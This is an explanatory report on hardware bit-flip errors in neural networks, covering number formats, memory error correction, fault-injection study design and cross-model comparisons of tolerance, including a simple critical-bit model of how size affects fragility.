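# Why some neural networks tolerate bit flips far better than others

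## Bits, number formats and how bit-flip experiments work

A bit flip is a hardware error that turns a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. The same rate of bit flips can leave one neural network almost unharmed and ruin another. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) flipped random bits in running networks. With one bit in a billion wrong, the image classifier ResNet-50 kept its accuracy, but the language model Llama-3.1-8B did no better than guessing.

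A neural network is a chain of layers that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, which are set during training and stay in memory while the model is in use. ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and Llama-3.1-8B about 8 billion. A layer's activations are the numbers it passes to the next layer. They change with every input, and the hardware discards most of them moments later.

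Most of the arithmetic happens in linear layers, which compute Y = XW. In a language model, X is a table of incoming activations with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word), and W is the table of weights. Every number in Y is a sum of products, x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ, from one row of X and one column of W. If a flip changes one weight by d, one number in every row of Y is off by d times the activation that the weight multiplies. The harm therefore also depends on the activation, and it grows in outlier channels, positions whose activations are persistently far larger than the rest. If the flip instead hits a single number in Y, only that token's row is wrong at first, though later layers may spread the error. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, aimed all their flips at linear layers because these do 94% of the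 computation in the language model Llama2-7B when it handles 1,024 tokens.

### How a number format divides its bits

How far a flip moves a number depends on which bit it hits and on the number format, the way the hardware writes a number in bits. Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits set the power of two, and the fraction bits (also called mantissa bits) set the digits within that power. In the 16-bit format BF16, the value is

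± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

and the leading 1 takes up no storage. The number 0.75, for example, has sign 0, exponent 126 and fraction bits 1000000, which is 1.5 × 2⁻¹. A flip in the lowest fraction bit changes it to about 0.754, and a flip in the highest fraction bit to 0.5. A flip in the sign bit gives −0.75, and one in the highest exponent bit gives a number with 39 digits.

| Format | Total bits | Sign | Exponent | Remaining bits |
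|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 1 | 8 | 23 fraction |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 | 8 | 7 fraction |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 10 fraction |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 fraction |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 fraction |
| Fixed point (16-bit example) | 16 | 1 | none | 15, split between whole part and fraction as the designer chooses |
| INT8 | 8 | 1 | none | 7 integer |

BF16 is FP32 with the last 16 fraction bits cut off, so it covers the same range with fewer digits. FP16 keeps more digits than BF16 but covers a much smaller range. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019), from Intel and Facebook, showed that networks trained in BF16 matched FP32 results without retuning, which FP16 requires. *ZipCCL* (2026) notes that BF16 has since become the most common format for training language models.

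Fixed-point numbers have no exponent. The designer fixes the position of the binary point in advance, so every number in the format falls within the same limited range. INT8 stores whole numbers from −128 to 127. Networks are usually converted to INT8 by quantisation, which means choosing a step size, rounding each weight to the nearest multiple of it, and storing the number of steps. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.4267 is stored as 43 and read back as 0.43. Networks tolerate rounding errors of this size well. A bit flip causes a larger error, but it changes an INT8 weight by at most 128 steps. An INT8 layer usually adds up the products of its weights and inputs in a 32-bit integer, so a flip in that running sum can do far more damage than a flip in a weight.

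### Where flips come from and what memory repairs

Particles from cosmic radiation can flip a bit. Sun and colleagues also list shrinking transistors and low operating voltages, both of which leave less margin between a 0 and a 1. Lowering the voltage saves energy but causes timing errors, which are modelled in *CREATE* (2026), a study of AI systems that control robots. Hardware can also develop faults as it ages. In *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs (the graphics processors on which most large networks run) from ByteDance's clusters. A quarter of the faults showed up in testing before deployment, but 40% surfaced only after about a year of service. The vendor attributed this to heavy computation slowly changing the resistance of the circuits. Attackers can also flip bits on purpose by disturbing memory, a technique called Rowhammer.

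Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits alongside the data. The usual scheme, SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection), can repair one flipped bit in a block, and can detect two but not repair them. With three or more flips, the memory may "correct" the wrong bit and return bad data without warning (*GPUThor*, 2026). Conventional SECDED adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, consider this excessive for neural networks, since many of the protected bits hardly matter. GPU memories typically use 16 check bits per 256 bits of data. Older or cheaper hardware often has no check bits, according to Chen, Tan and colleagues in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*.

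Because the memory repairs single flips, many studies of language models flip two bits in the same weight. Sun and colleagues do this because, they argue, error correction cannot undo a double flip. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) does the same. This reasoning is incomplete, because SECDED still detects a double flip. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), a study of a machine with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs, reports that after detection the GPU replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare, and that newer GPUs can also end the program that was using the bad address. A double flip in protected memory would therefore not normally reach the model as an undetected error. The two flips also need not land in the same weight, because a protected block of 256 bits holds sixteen BF16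 weights.

Real memory faults do cluster, though. Ko and colleagues describe how one defective driver circuit can corrupt up to 32 neighbouring bits at once. The double flip is probably best read as a stand-in for errors that get past the protection. It is a harsher test than a single flip, because two random flips in a BF16 weight hit the highest exponent bit one time in eight, compared with one in sixteen for a single flip. Huang, Di and Li (2026) used single flips in the main experiments of *Not All Errors Are Equal*, arguing that some GPUs and on-chip memories lack full protection and that one flip is the smallest disturbance from which to study how errors spread.

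Error correction in memory does not fix arithmetic errors inside the processor. In the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, the number of memory errors did not correlate with the wrong results.

### How often it happens

Silent data corruption is a wrong result produced without a crash or warning. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the best recent figure for its frequency in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*. They ran a detector alongside language-model training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible failure in training. The rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google reports a similar frequency of one event every one to two weeks in clusters of its own TPU chips. The ByteDance count is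 more likely too low than too high, because the detector sampled only part of the computation and other checks found one more faulty GPU.

All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same devices, which suggests damaged hardware rather than stray particles. In one incident, a single bit flipped in a stored intermediate value, and the memory's error correction, which should have caught it, did not trigger. Another GPU got a matrix multiplication wrong in different ways on different runs, but only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. It returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity. Most experiments instead assume that flips occur at random and independently of the data. They can measure how much harm a flip does, but not how often real hardware produces that flip.

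### Choices that make studies differ

Deliberately flipping bits to see how the output changes is called fault injection. Two teams can inject faults into the same network and report very different tolerance because they made different choices when setting up the experiment.

Researchers running bit-flip experiments must choose whether to simulate a memory fault or a computation fault. A memory fault corrupts a stored value, usually a weight, and affects every calculation that uses it until the system reloads it. A computation fault changes one intermediate result once. Huang and colleagues compared the two across three language models. When the flip occurred while the models were reading the prompt, average accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 42.4% to 40.2% with computation faults and to 38.2% with memory faults. The model reuses a corrupted weight throughout a long answer,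 so the weight has many chances to cause errors. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the order reversed when the flip occurred as the model produced its first token. Computation faults cut accuracy from 76.3% to 73.4%, and memory faults only to 75.8%. The first token is the answer in that test, so a disturbed activation affects it directly. Sun and colleagues judged memory faults more harmful overall, but their memory faults always flipped two bits, while some of their computation faults flipped only one.

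The number of flips matters at least as much. Some experimenters fix a bit error rate, the probability that any given bit flips, so larger models receive more flips. In BF16, the weights of ResNet-50 take up about 400 million bits and those of Llama-3.1-8B about 128 billion. At a rate of one in a billion, an average of 0.4 weight bits flip in ResNet-50 and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. This difference may explain some of the gap that opened this section. Results also depend on which numbers are exposed to flips. Ko and colleagues flipped bits in activations as well as weights. They count about 156 billion activations and 1 billion weights for the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, so more than 99% of the flips in that model hit activations. A tolerable error rate from their experiment is therefore not comparable with one from a test on weights alone.

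Other teams inject exactly one fault per run, whatever the size of the model. Sun and colleagues defend this as realistic because an answer takes seconds at most, and two independent faults in that time are very unlikely. Their average loss of performance was 2.28%, and the worst was 13.09%. These figures measure the damage per fault and don't account for bigger models having more places for a fault to occur. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, varied the number of faults from one to eight, and the share of runs that crashed or gave a changed output rose from 21.7% to 85.6%. Mubarik and colleagues flipped the same bit position in every number of a chosen table at once. This isolates the effect of each bit position, although no hardware fails that way.

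Experimenters also decide whether to flip bits at random or choose them deliberately. Random flips give an estimate of typical damage, which can mislead when a few critical bits (bits that can each badly degrade the model when flipped alone) cause most of the harm. At an error rate of one in a hundred million, most of Ko and colleagues' runs of ResNet-50 stayed reasonably accurate while some collapsed towards zero, so their average accuracy matches hardly any single run. Choosing the bits deliberately shows how bad the damage can get but gives little information about how likely it is.

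Then there is the level at which the flip goes in. Chai and colleagues distinguish three:

- At the level of the algorithm, software such as PyTorch changes a weight or activation between layers. This is fast enough for millions of trials (Sun and colleagues ran more than 13 million), but it leaves out how the GPU actually carries out the work.
- At the level of the GPU instruction, a tool flips a bit in a register while the real program runs on a real GPU. This is slower, and it also catches faults in numbers that are not part of the network at all, such as memory addresses.
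- At the level of the chip, a simulator models the circuits themselves. This is the most faithful approach and can be orders of magnitude slower than a real GPU. Manufacturers also keep the designs of recent GPUs secret, so the simulators cover mostly old ones.

The level at which faults are injected affects what an experiment can find. In the instruction-level tests, a large share of the faults caused crashes, often because the program tried to use an invalid address. Of 200 silent corruptions that Chai and colleagues traced, 89% came from wrong numerical values and 11% from wrong addresses. An experiment that only edits weights and activations would miss the address errors and most of the crashes.

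Researchers define "corruption" differently. Chai and colleagues count any output that differs from the fault-free one by even one token, whereas Sun and colleagues, for multiple-choice and mathematics questions, count only a wrong final answer. Researchers also choose how much loss to accept. Mubarik and colleagues allow a 1% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for language models and a drop of one percentage point in accuracy for image classifiers.

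Most of this work concerns models that have finished training, but Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) inject faults into the GPU's matrix-multiply instructions while a language model is still learning. Instead of injecting faults, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compares training on healthy machines with training on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service as faulty. The errors in such a study are real, but researchers cannot choose which bit flips or repeat the same flip in a second model, as they would need to do to compare networks.

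## How much tolerance differs between models

Results depend heavily on the set-up, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that run the same test on several networks. *Ares* (Reagen, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) was the first large comparison of this kind. The team flipped random bits in six trained networks to find the rate of bit flips at which each began to make more mistakes.

### Six networks in one fixed-point format

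The six networks range from small ones that recognize handwritten digits to large ones that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Four are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image and so use each weight many times. LeNetFC is fully connected, so every number in one layer feeds into every number in the next. TiGRU is a recurrent network, which processes a sound recording step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next.

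| Network | Type | Task | Layers | Weights | Smallest weight format without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNetFC | fully connected | handwritten digits | 3 | 270,000 | 8 bits |
| LeNetCNN | convolutional | handwritten digits | 4 | 600,000 | 10 bits |
| CF-VGG | convolutional | small photographs, 10 categories | 12 | 7.9 million | 12 bits |
| TiGRU | recurrent | spoken digits | 3 | 10 million | 14 bits |
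| ResNet-50 | convolutional | ImageNet | 54 | 25 million | 16 bits |
| VGG16 | convolutional | ImageNet | 16 | 135 million | 12 bits |

For the main comparison, Reagen and colleagues stored all the weights in one 16-bit fixed-point format, with three bits before the binary point and 13 after it. ResNet-50 needs all 16 bits to keep its accuracy, while the other five networks need fewer. The team then flipped bits at random across all the weights and ran each network on its test data at a range of bit error rates. Each flip stayed in place for the whole test. They defined the tolerable error rate as the highest rate at which a network made no more mistakes than it did without flips.

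VGG16 tolerated a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or four wrong bits in a billion. LeNetCNN tolerated 6 × 10⁻⁶, or six in a million, which is 1,500 times as high. The other four networks fell in between.

Fixed-point numbers have no exponent bits, so exponent bits cannot have caused this spread. A flip in fixed point cannot move a weight more than a few units from zero, as it can in BF16. Exponents may well still widen the differences between floating-point networks.

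The experiment does not show what caused the spread. VGG16 has about 225 times as many weights as LeNetCNN, so it receives about 225 times as many flips at the same flip rate. It also has four times as many layers and a much harder task. Even without any flips, VGG16 misclassified 35% of its test images, compared with 0.9% for LeNetCNN. Six networks are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

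Reagen and colleagues also checked their simulation against a real chip. They lowered the voltage of the chip's weight memory until bits began to fail, while counters on the chip recorded the error rate. Then they simulated random flips at the same rate. The classification errors in the simulation and on the chip differed by 12% on average, which supports the assumption that low-voltage errors fall more or less at random. But the chip ran only a small digit-reading network, at error rates between roughly 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Those rates are thousands of times higher than the one at which VGG16 starts to lose accuracy, and the team did not run this check on a large network.

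The 1,500-fold figure also depends on the decision to accept no loss of accuracy. As the error rate rises, accuracy stays flat, then declines slowly, then collapses at a rate orders of magnitude above the one that causes the first measurable loss. When the team injected faults into one part of a network at a time, VGG16 had the longest slow decline and ResNet-50 the shortest. VGG16 therefore has the lowest tolerable error rate of the six models by the no-loss standard, but a user who could accept a few more mistakes might find ResNet-50 more fragile than VGG16.

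The differences can be even larger within a single network. One layer of CF-VGG tolerated an error rate 2,781 times as high as another part of the same network. The most tolerant layer in CF-VGG and the least tolerant part of VGG16 differed by five orders of magnitude. Layer size explains some of this, because the tolerant layer belongs to a group that holds only 270,000 of CF-VGG's 7.9 million weights and so receives few flips at any given rate.

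Tolerance also depends on whether the flips hit weights or activations. In VGG16 and ResNet-50, activations tolerated error rates up to 50 times as high as weights did. Reagen and colleagues suggest this is because a convolutional layer applies each weight across the whole image, while a wrong activation affects only a small area. They offer this as intuition and did not test it. Large networks also tolerated fewer activation errors than small ones. The two ImageNet networks tolerated rates of 2 × 10⁻⁷ or less, while LeNetFC, LeNetCNN and TiGRU tolerated 10⁻⁵ or more.

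Finally, the number format affected error tolerance even when it had no exponent. LeNetFC tolerated ten times as many errors in its own 8-bit format as in the shared 16-bit one, because the smaller format covers a narrower range of values.

### Sixteen models in floating point

Mubarik and colleagues at the chip maker AMD compared 16 more recent models in FP16, BF16 and FP32. Most are transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer alternates between attention, which combines information from different tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Three of the 16 are convolutional networks without this kind of attention.

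Another experiment measured how many low-order bits in each number could go unprotected, instead of raising the error rate. The stress test flipped one bit position throughout a table of numbers, starting with the lowest bit and moving up. A model's count is the number of low-order positions that can be flipped this way, one at a time, before quality falls past a set limit. In FP16, a count of 6 means the model can cope when every number in the table is off by up to about 3%, and a count of 10 means it can cope with errors of up to 50%.

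| Models | Kind | FP16 | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | image generator | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| SD3.5-Medium | image generator | 6 | 4 | ran out of memory |
| DiT-XL/2 | image generator | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| PixArt-α | image generator | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| GPT-2 Medium | language model | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| Whisper-small | speech recogniser | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| Llama-3 8B | language model | 9 | 7 | 23 |
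| Phi-3-mini, Falcon-7B | language models | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| Mistral-7B | language model | 10 | 7 | 24 |
| MobileNetV3-L | convolutional classifier | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 | convolutional classifiers | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| ViT-L/16 | transformer for images | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERT-base | text classifier | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| Swin-B | transformer for images | 14 | 8 | 27 |

In FP16, the counts range from 6 for two of the image generators to 14 for the image classifier Swin-B. FP16 has ten fraction bits, so a count of 14 also includes four of the five exponent bits. Five of the 16 models have counts above ten, which does not fit well with the paper's summary that the collapse occurs at the boundary between fraction and exponent.

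The image generators may look more fragile than they are. Mubarik and colleagues scored them by comparing each picture, pixel by pixel, with the one the same model produces without faults. A generator that responded to a flip with a different but equally good picture would score badly. The limit also differs between kinds of model. For image generators it is a sudden drop of more than five decibels in the pixel comparison, and for speech recognition it is one extra percentage point of wrong words. A 6 for an image generator and a 9 for a language model are therefore not on the same scale.

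Above the safe bits, damage can rise steeply. With flips in 1% of the numbers, Llama-3 8B's perplexity rose from its normal 6.64 to 6.81 when the lowest exponent bit flipped, to 7.01 for the next bit up, and to 98.6 for the one after that. Over three neighbouring bits, the similarity of SD3.5-Medium's pictures to the fault-free ones fell from 95% to 87% and then 57%. Mubarik and colleagues describe a steep rise in damage in all the models, but their figures for the classifiers are milder. ViT-L/16's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 73.4% at the third bit. BERT-base lost at most 1.5 percentage points and did slightly better at the third bit than at the first two.

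Mubarik and colleagues also tested whether the structure of attention predicts the count. A transformer runs several attention heads in parallel, and in some models groups of heads share part of their stored data, which could plausibly make a model more or less tolerant. Across the five language models, the correlation between the degree of sharing and the count was close to zero (−0.03, where 1 or −1 would be perfect). This is weak evidence because the five models have only two different counts in FP16, 9 and 10, and with so few models only a near-perfect correlation could have been distinguished from chance.

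The paper concludes from this result and the similar pattern in convolutional networks that the number format, not the model, sets the threshold. The table only partly supports this conclusion. Every format has harmless low bits and harmful high ones, but the position in FP16 where flips become harmful varies by eight bits from model to model.

Further tests suggest that the values passing through a model also affect its tolerance. Forcing the sign bit of attention scores to "positive" raised perplexity more than 1,500-fold. Forcing it to "negative" raised perplexity by less than 10%, because most of these scores are already negative or close to zero. Flipping two or three neighbouring bits at once reduced the lowest counts by at most one position for each extra bit.

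The counts also don't show some large differences between models. In a separate experiment, Mubarik and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to one layer at a time.

| Model | Measure | Least sensitive layer | Most sensitive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | perplexity, as a multiple of normal | 12.5 | 174,520 |
| Falcon-7B | perplexity, as a multiple of normal | 1.05 | 189.9 |
| BERT-base | change in accuracy, percentage points | −0.34 | −8.03 |
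| Whisper-small | change in wrong words, percentage points | −0.64 | +86.90 |
| ViT-L/16 | change in output, on a scale from 0 to 200 | 0.0000 | 0.0467 |
| DiT-XL/2 | similarity to fault-free image, decibels | 30.24 | 16.55 |
| PixArt-α | similarity to fault-free image, decibels | 30.15 | 18.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | similarity to fault-free image, decibels | 26.34 | 20.85 |

Llama-3 8B and Falcon-7B are about the same size, and their FP16 counts differ by one. Yet noise in the most sensitive layer did about 900 times as much damage to Llama's perplexity as to Falcon's. Noise had little effect in any layer of ViT-L/16. These results are for noise, which affects models differently from bit flips. In SD3.5-Medium, flips did far more harm than noise of the same overall strength, because a few flips produce extreme values while noise changes every number slightly.

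### Why the two comparisons seem to disagree

Mubarik and colleagues also flipped bits at random, and they report that all 16 models stayed within 1% of their normal quality as long as no more than one number in 10,000 had a flipped bit. For a 16-bit format, this is a bit error rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. That rate equals the tolerance of LeNetCNN, the most tolerant network in the Ares comparison, and is 1,500 times the rate VGG16 tolerated. Both studies tested ResNet-50, which looks far more robust in the later one.

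The 1% claim probably understates how much the image generators degrade. Mubarik and colleagues illustrate it with SD3.5-Medium, whose score stays above 24 decibels up to that rate. But the same model scored about 33 decibels with almost no faults in another of their tests, so a fall to 24 would be much more than 1%.

Most of the disagreement, though, probably comes from which values each study flipped. Reagen and colleagues' headline figures are for stored weights. Mubarik and colleagues mainly flipped intermediate results, such as attention scores and the outputs of feed-forward blocks. Their proposed memory design fully protects the weights because flipping the sign bit in Llama-3 8B's BF16 weights raised its perplexity to about 130,000. That figure probably comes from the same stress test, so it exaggerates the effect of one stray flip.

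Small vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch like a token, give results much closer to those for VGG16. In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the stored weights of two such models, ViT-tiny and DeiT-tiny. In both FP32 and FP16, average accuracy was already falling sharply at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁸. These models have only 5.7 million weights, against VGG16's 135 million, so a small network in floating point can be about as fragile as a large one in fixed point.

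Measured tolerance also depends on how much accuracy loss is accepted. Mubarik and colleagues allow classifiers to lose one percentage point, while the Ares figures are based on no loss at all. A zero-loss limit is sensitive to chance, since a single extra mistake on the test images exceeds it. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) uses a limit that is less sensitive to chance, the highest error rate at which accuracy shows no loss within a 95% confidence interval.

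The two main measures also capture different things. A tolerable error rate depends on both the number of flips and the harm each one does, so a network can score badly simply because it is large. The count of unprotected bits assumes one flip in every number in the table, so it depends only on how big an error the model can absorb. A large model and a small one can therefore have the same count but very different tolerable error rates.

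Average accuracy can be misleading here too, as it was for Ko and colleagues' ResNet-50. At a rate of 10⁻⁸, the FP32 models that Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested receive about two flips per run. Only about one run in 18 would include a flip in the highest exponent bit, where the researchers found flips to be by far the most harmful. The average therefore probably combines many runs with little accuracy loss and a few with severe loss.

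*Rotated Robustness* (2026) shows this split in the small language model OPT-125M with INT8 weights. At a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, most of 500 runs stayed close to normal perplexity, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it rose above 100, and the worst run reached 6,442. Whether OPT-125M tolerates this rate depends on whether the user cares about the typical run or the worst one. Even so, most runs stayed close to normal at an error rate 75,000 times VGG16's limit, and different loss criteria alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

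### Families and sizes of language models

Chai and colleagues compared three families of language models in two sizes each: GPT-2 (124 and 774 million weights), Llama 3.2 (1.2 and 3.2 billion) and Qwen3 (0.6 and 1.7 billion). In their instruction-level tests, Qwen3-0.6B had the highest share of faults that crashed the program or changed its output. Within each family, the larger model had a lower share.

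The study's other results don't consistently favor large models. Chai and colleagues measured how often an error inside one component changed the output. By this measure, the larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models did 44% and 46% better than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama 3.2 did 15% worse. When they sorted the same kind of errors by layer, GPT-2-large had a markedly higher error rate than the small GPT-2. They do not explain how this fits with its better result by component.

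They also tried six tasks, with between one and eight faults per run. Larger models were more reliable than smaller ones from the same family in only seven of the 18 comparisons. The larger Llama 3.2 model was more reliable than the smaller one on two tasks where the larger GPT-2 and Qwen3 models were less reliable. Each comparison rests on little evidence, because the fault-injection tool is so slow that the team could use only a few questions or a single passage of text per task.

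The team judged GPT-2 the most fault-tolerant model overall. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, GPT-2-large answered correctly in 36.4% of runs after eight faults, compared with 25.0% for Llama-3.2-1B. But on WikiText-2, a text-prediction test, GPT-2's share of unharmed runs fell from 68.6% with one fault to less than 10% with eight. The older, simpler model's advantage, if real, does not hold for every task.

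All of these gaps are far smaller than a thousandfold. One reason is that the measure includes crashes, which depend more on the program running on the GPU than on what the network has learned. Silent errors depend much more on the numerical values involved. When Chai and colleagues flipped the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit register, the output silently changed in 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. Flipping low-order bits silently changed the output in less than 1% of runs.

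The component that turns the last activations into a choice of next token was the part of the models most vulnerable to errors. In Qwen3-0.6B, more than 18% of the errors there changed the output. The figure was mostly between 3% and 6% for attention and feed-forward blocks, and generally below 2% for normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

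Transformers and convolutional networks process images in very different ways, so they might differ greatly in how well they tolerate bit flips. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared four vision transformers with the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They ran all six in INT8 on the same 10,000 ImageNet images and flipped random bits in the results of individual multiplications and additions.

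ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the transformers Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24 at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Above these rates, accuracy fell steeply to zero in both ResNets and more gradually in the transformers. The rates are calculated over the bits in every arithmetic result, so they don't directly measure tolerance to errors in stored weights.

Xue and colleagues suggest that transformers cope better because attention draws on the whole image, so an error in one part of the input has less influence on the output. Within the transformers, protecting only the attention blocks recovered much less accuracy than protecting only the feed-forward blocks, so errors in attention did less harm. The team attributes this difference mainly to softmax, the step in attention that squeezes scores into the range from 0 to 1, however large an error makes them.

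A threefold difference is small next to the 1,500-fold spread in the Ares comparison. Mubarik and colleagues' table shows no consistent difference between transformers and convolutional networks. ViT-L/16, a transformer, has the same count as the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 in each of the three formats. Whether a network is a transformer or convolutional seems to be a poor predictor of its tolerance.

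Vision transformers differ far more among themselves. *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) reports tests on seven of them. All seven used INT8 weights and classified ImageNet pictures, yet their tolerable error rates spanned several orders of magnitude. Larger models that cut the image into smaller patches tended to tolerate more errors, whereas in the Ares comparison the largest network tolerated the fewest. The seven models also differ in image resolution and in how their developers trained them, so model size and patch size may not fully explain the differences in tolerance.

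Simulated flips don't show how many faults occur while a model runs, which matters in practice. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* by running six vision transformers on a small AI chip in a neutron beam and counting wrong outputs. ViT-16, which has 16 attention heads, failed five times as often as ViT-8, which has eight. A version of ViT-8 that uses convolutions to prepare the image patches had the lowest failure rate of the six.

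In the same experiment, three EfficientFormer models failed at similar rates, although the largest was about 2.6 times the size of the smallest. Coelho and colleagues therefore suggest that the number of attention heads matters more than their internal size, which had almost no effect when they tested single heads. But ViT-16 also has wider heads and larger patches than ViT-8. The beam also strikes the whole chip for as long as the model runs, so a model that uses more of the chip for longer will collect more faults, even if each fault does no more harm.

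## Model size and the number of critical bits

A larger network receives more flips at the same bit error rate, so size alone can make it look fragile. The strength of this effect depends on how many of the bits are critical and whether larger models have more of them.

### The critical-bit model

Suppose that a network has K critical bits. A flip in any of them ruins the output, and flips anywhere else do nothing. If each bit flips with probability p, a given critical bit stays intact with probability 1 − p. When flips are independent of each other, the chance that all K critical bits stay intact is

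(1 − p)^K ≈ e^(−pK)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The product pK is the average number of critical flips in a run. To keep the risk of collapse below a small value r, the error rate must stay below about r/K. A network with ten times as many critical bits therefore tolerates a tenth of the error rate.

If half of the weights in a network with 25 million FP32 weights, about the size of ResNet-50, contain one critical bit each, K is 12.5 million. At an error rate of 10⁻⁸, each run has an average of eight bit flips but only 0.125 critical ones, so 88% of runs are unharmed. At 10⁻⁶, the average is 12.5 critical flips, and about four runs in a million are unharmed. The table gives the share of unharmed runs for this network and for two others, one with a tenth as many critical bits and one with ten times as many.

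| Bit error rate | K = 1.25 million | K = 12.5 million | K = 125 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 98.8% | 88% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 98.8% | 88% | 29% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 88% | 29% | 0.0004% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 29% | 0.0004% | practically none |

The model assumes that flips are independent, but real memory faults often cluster. At the same average rate, clustering leaves more runs with no flips and puts more flips in each of the others. The model also assumes that each critical bit does its damage alone and for every input, and that the remaining bits are harmless no matter how many of them flip together.

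A result from Chai and colleagues suggests that faults act more or less independently. The share of their runs that crashed or gave a changed output rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. If the eight faults acted independently, the share would be 1 − 0.783⁸, or about 86%. The share includes crashes as well as changed outputs, so this is not a clean test of what happens inside the network.

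### Converting error rates into flips

Multiplying a network's tolerable error rate by its number of bits gives the number of flips it tolerates, which removes the direct effect of size. The following table shows this number for the most and least tolerant networks in the Ares comparison. The bottom row is calculated from the weight counts and error rates that Reagen and colleagues published, with 16 bits per weight.

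| | VGG16 | LeNetCNN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 135 million | 0.6 million | 225 |
| Weight bits | 2.16 billion | 9.6 million | 225 |
| Tolerable error rate | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,500 |
| Average flips at that rate | about 9 | about 58 | 7 |

The 1,500-fold gap in error rates corresponds to a roughly sevenfold gap in the number of flips. In the critical-bit model, the number of tolerable flips depends only on the share of bits that are critical, not on network size. VGG16 would then have about seven times LeNetCNN's share of critical bits, and the difference in size would account for the rest of the 1,500-fold gap.

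This is arithmetic, though, not an experiment on size. The two networks also differ in depth and task, and either difference could change how much harm a flip does. To isolate the effect of size, someone would have to train one design at several sizes on the same data and flip bits in each version.

The calculation also treats all weights alike. About 120 million of VGG16's weights are in fully connected layers, which use each weight once per image, while nearly all of LeNetCNN's weights are in convolutional layers. If flips in the fully connected layers did no harm, and only convolutional weights were counted, VGG16 would tolerate about one flip and LeNetCNN about 57, so the gap would be closer to 60-fold. That assumption is extreme, but the sevenfold figure does depend on which weights count towards a network's size.

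A smaller result from Reagen and colleagues shows more directly that damage depends on the number of flips. As they raised the bit error rate in the last layer of LeNetFC, which has only 1,000 weights, the classification error rose in steps. Each step came at the rate where one more bit flipped on average.

### Why averages mislead

If a few bits do most of the harm, runs fall into two groups: those in which a critical bit flipped and those in which none did. The average accuracy is then a mixture of the two:

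average accuracy = e^(−pK) × normal accuracy + (1 − e^(−pK)) × accuracy after collapse

Suppose the example network with 12.5 million critical bits normally classifies 76% of images correctly, and almost none after a collapse. At an error rate of 10⁻⁸, its average accuracy is 67%, but each run scores either 76% or close to zero, and the median run scores 76%. A network that loses nine points in every run would have the same average but be a very different problem for its users. At 10⁻⁷, only 29% of runs avoid collapse, so the average falls to 22% and the median run collapses.

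Real results are also skewed, though less clearly. Reagen and colleagues ran LeNetCNN with 100 random patterns of bit flips at a flip rate of 10⁻³. The mean error was 12.2% and the median only 6.8%, so a minority of bad runs pulled up the mean. In the runs that raised the mean most, the network tended to get about half of the ten digits wrong. Even the median error was well above the fault-free network's 0.9%, so some of the damage must have built up gradually from many flips.

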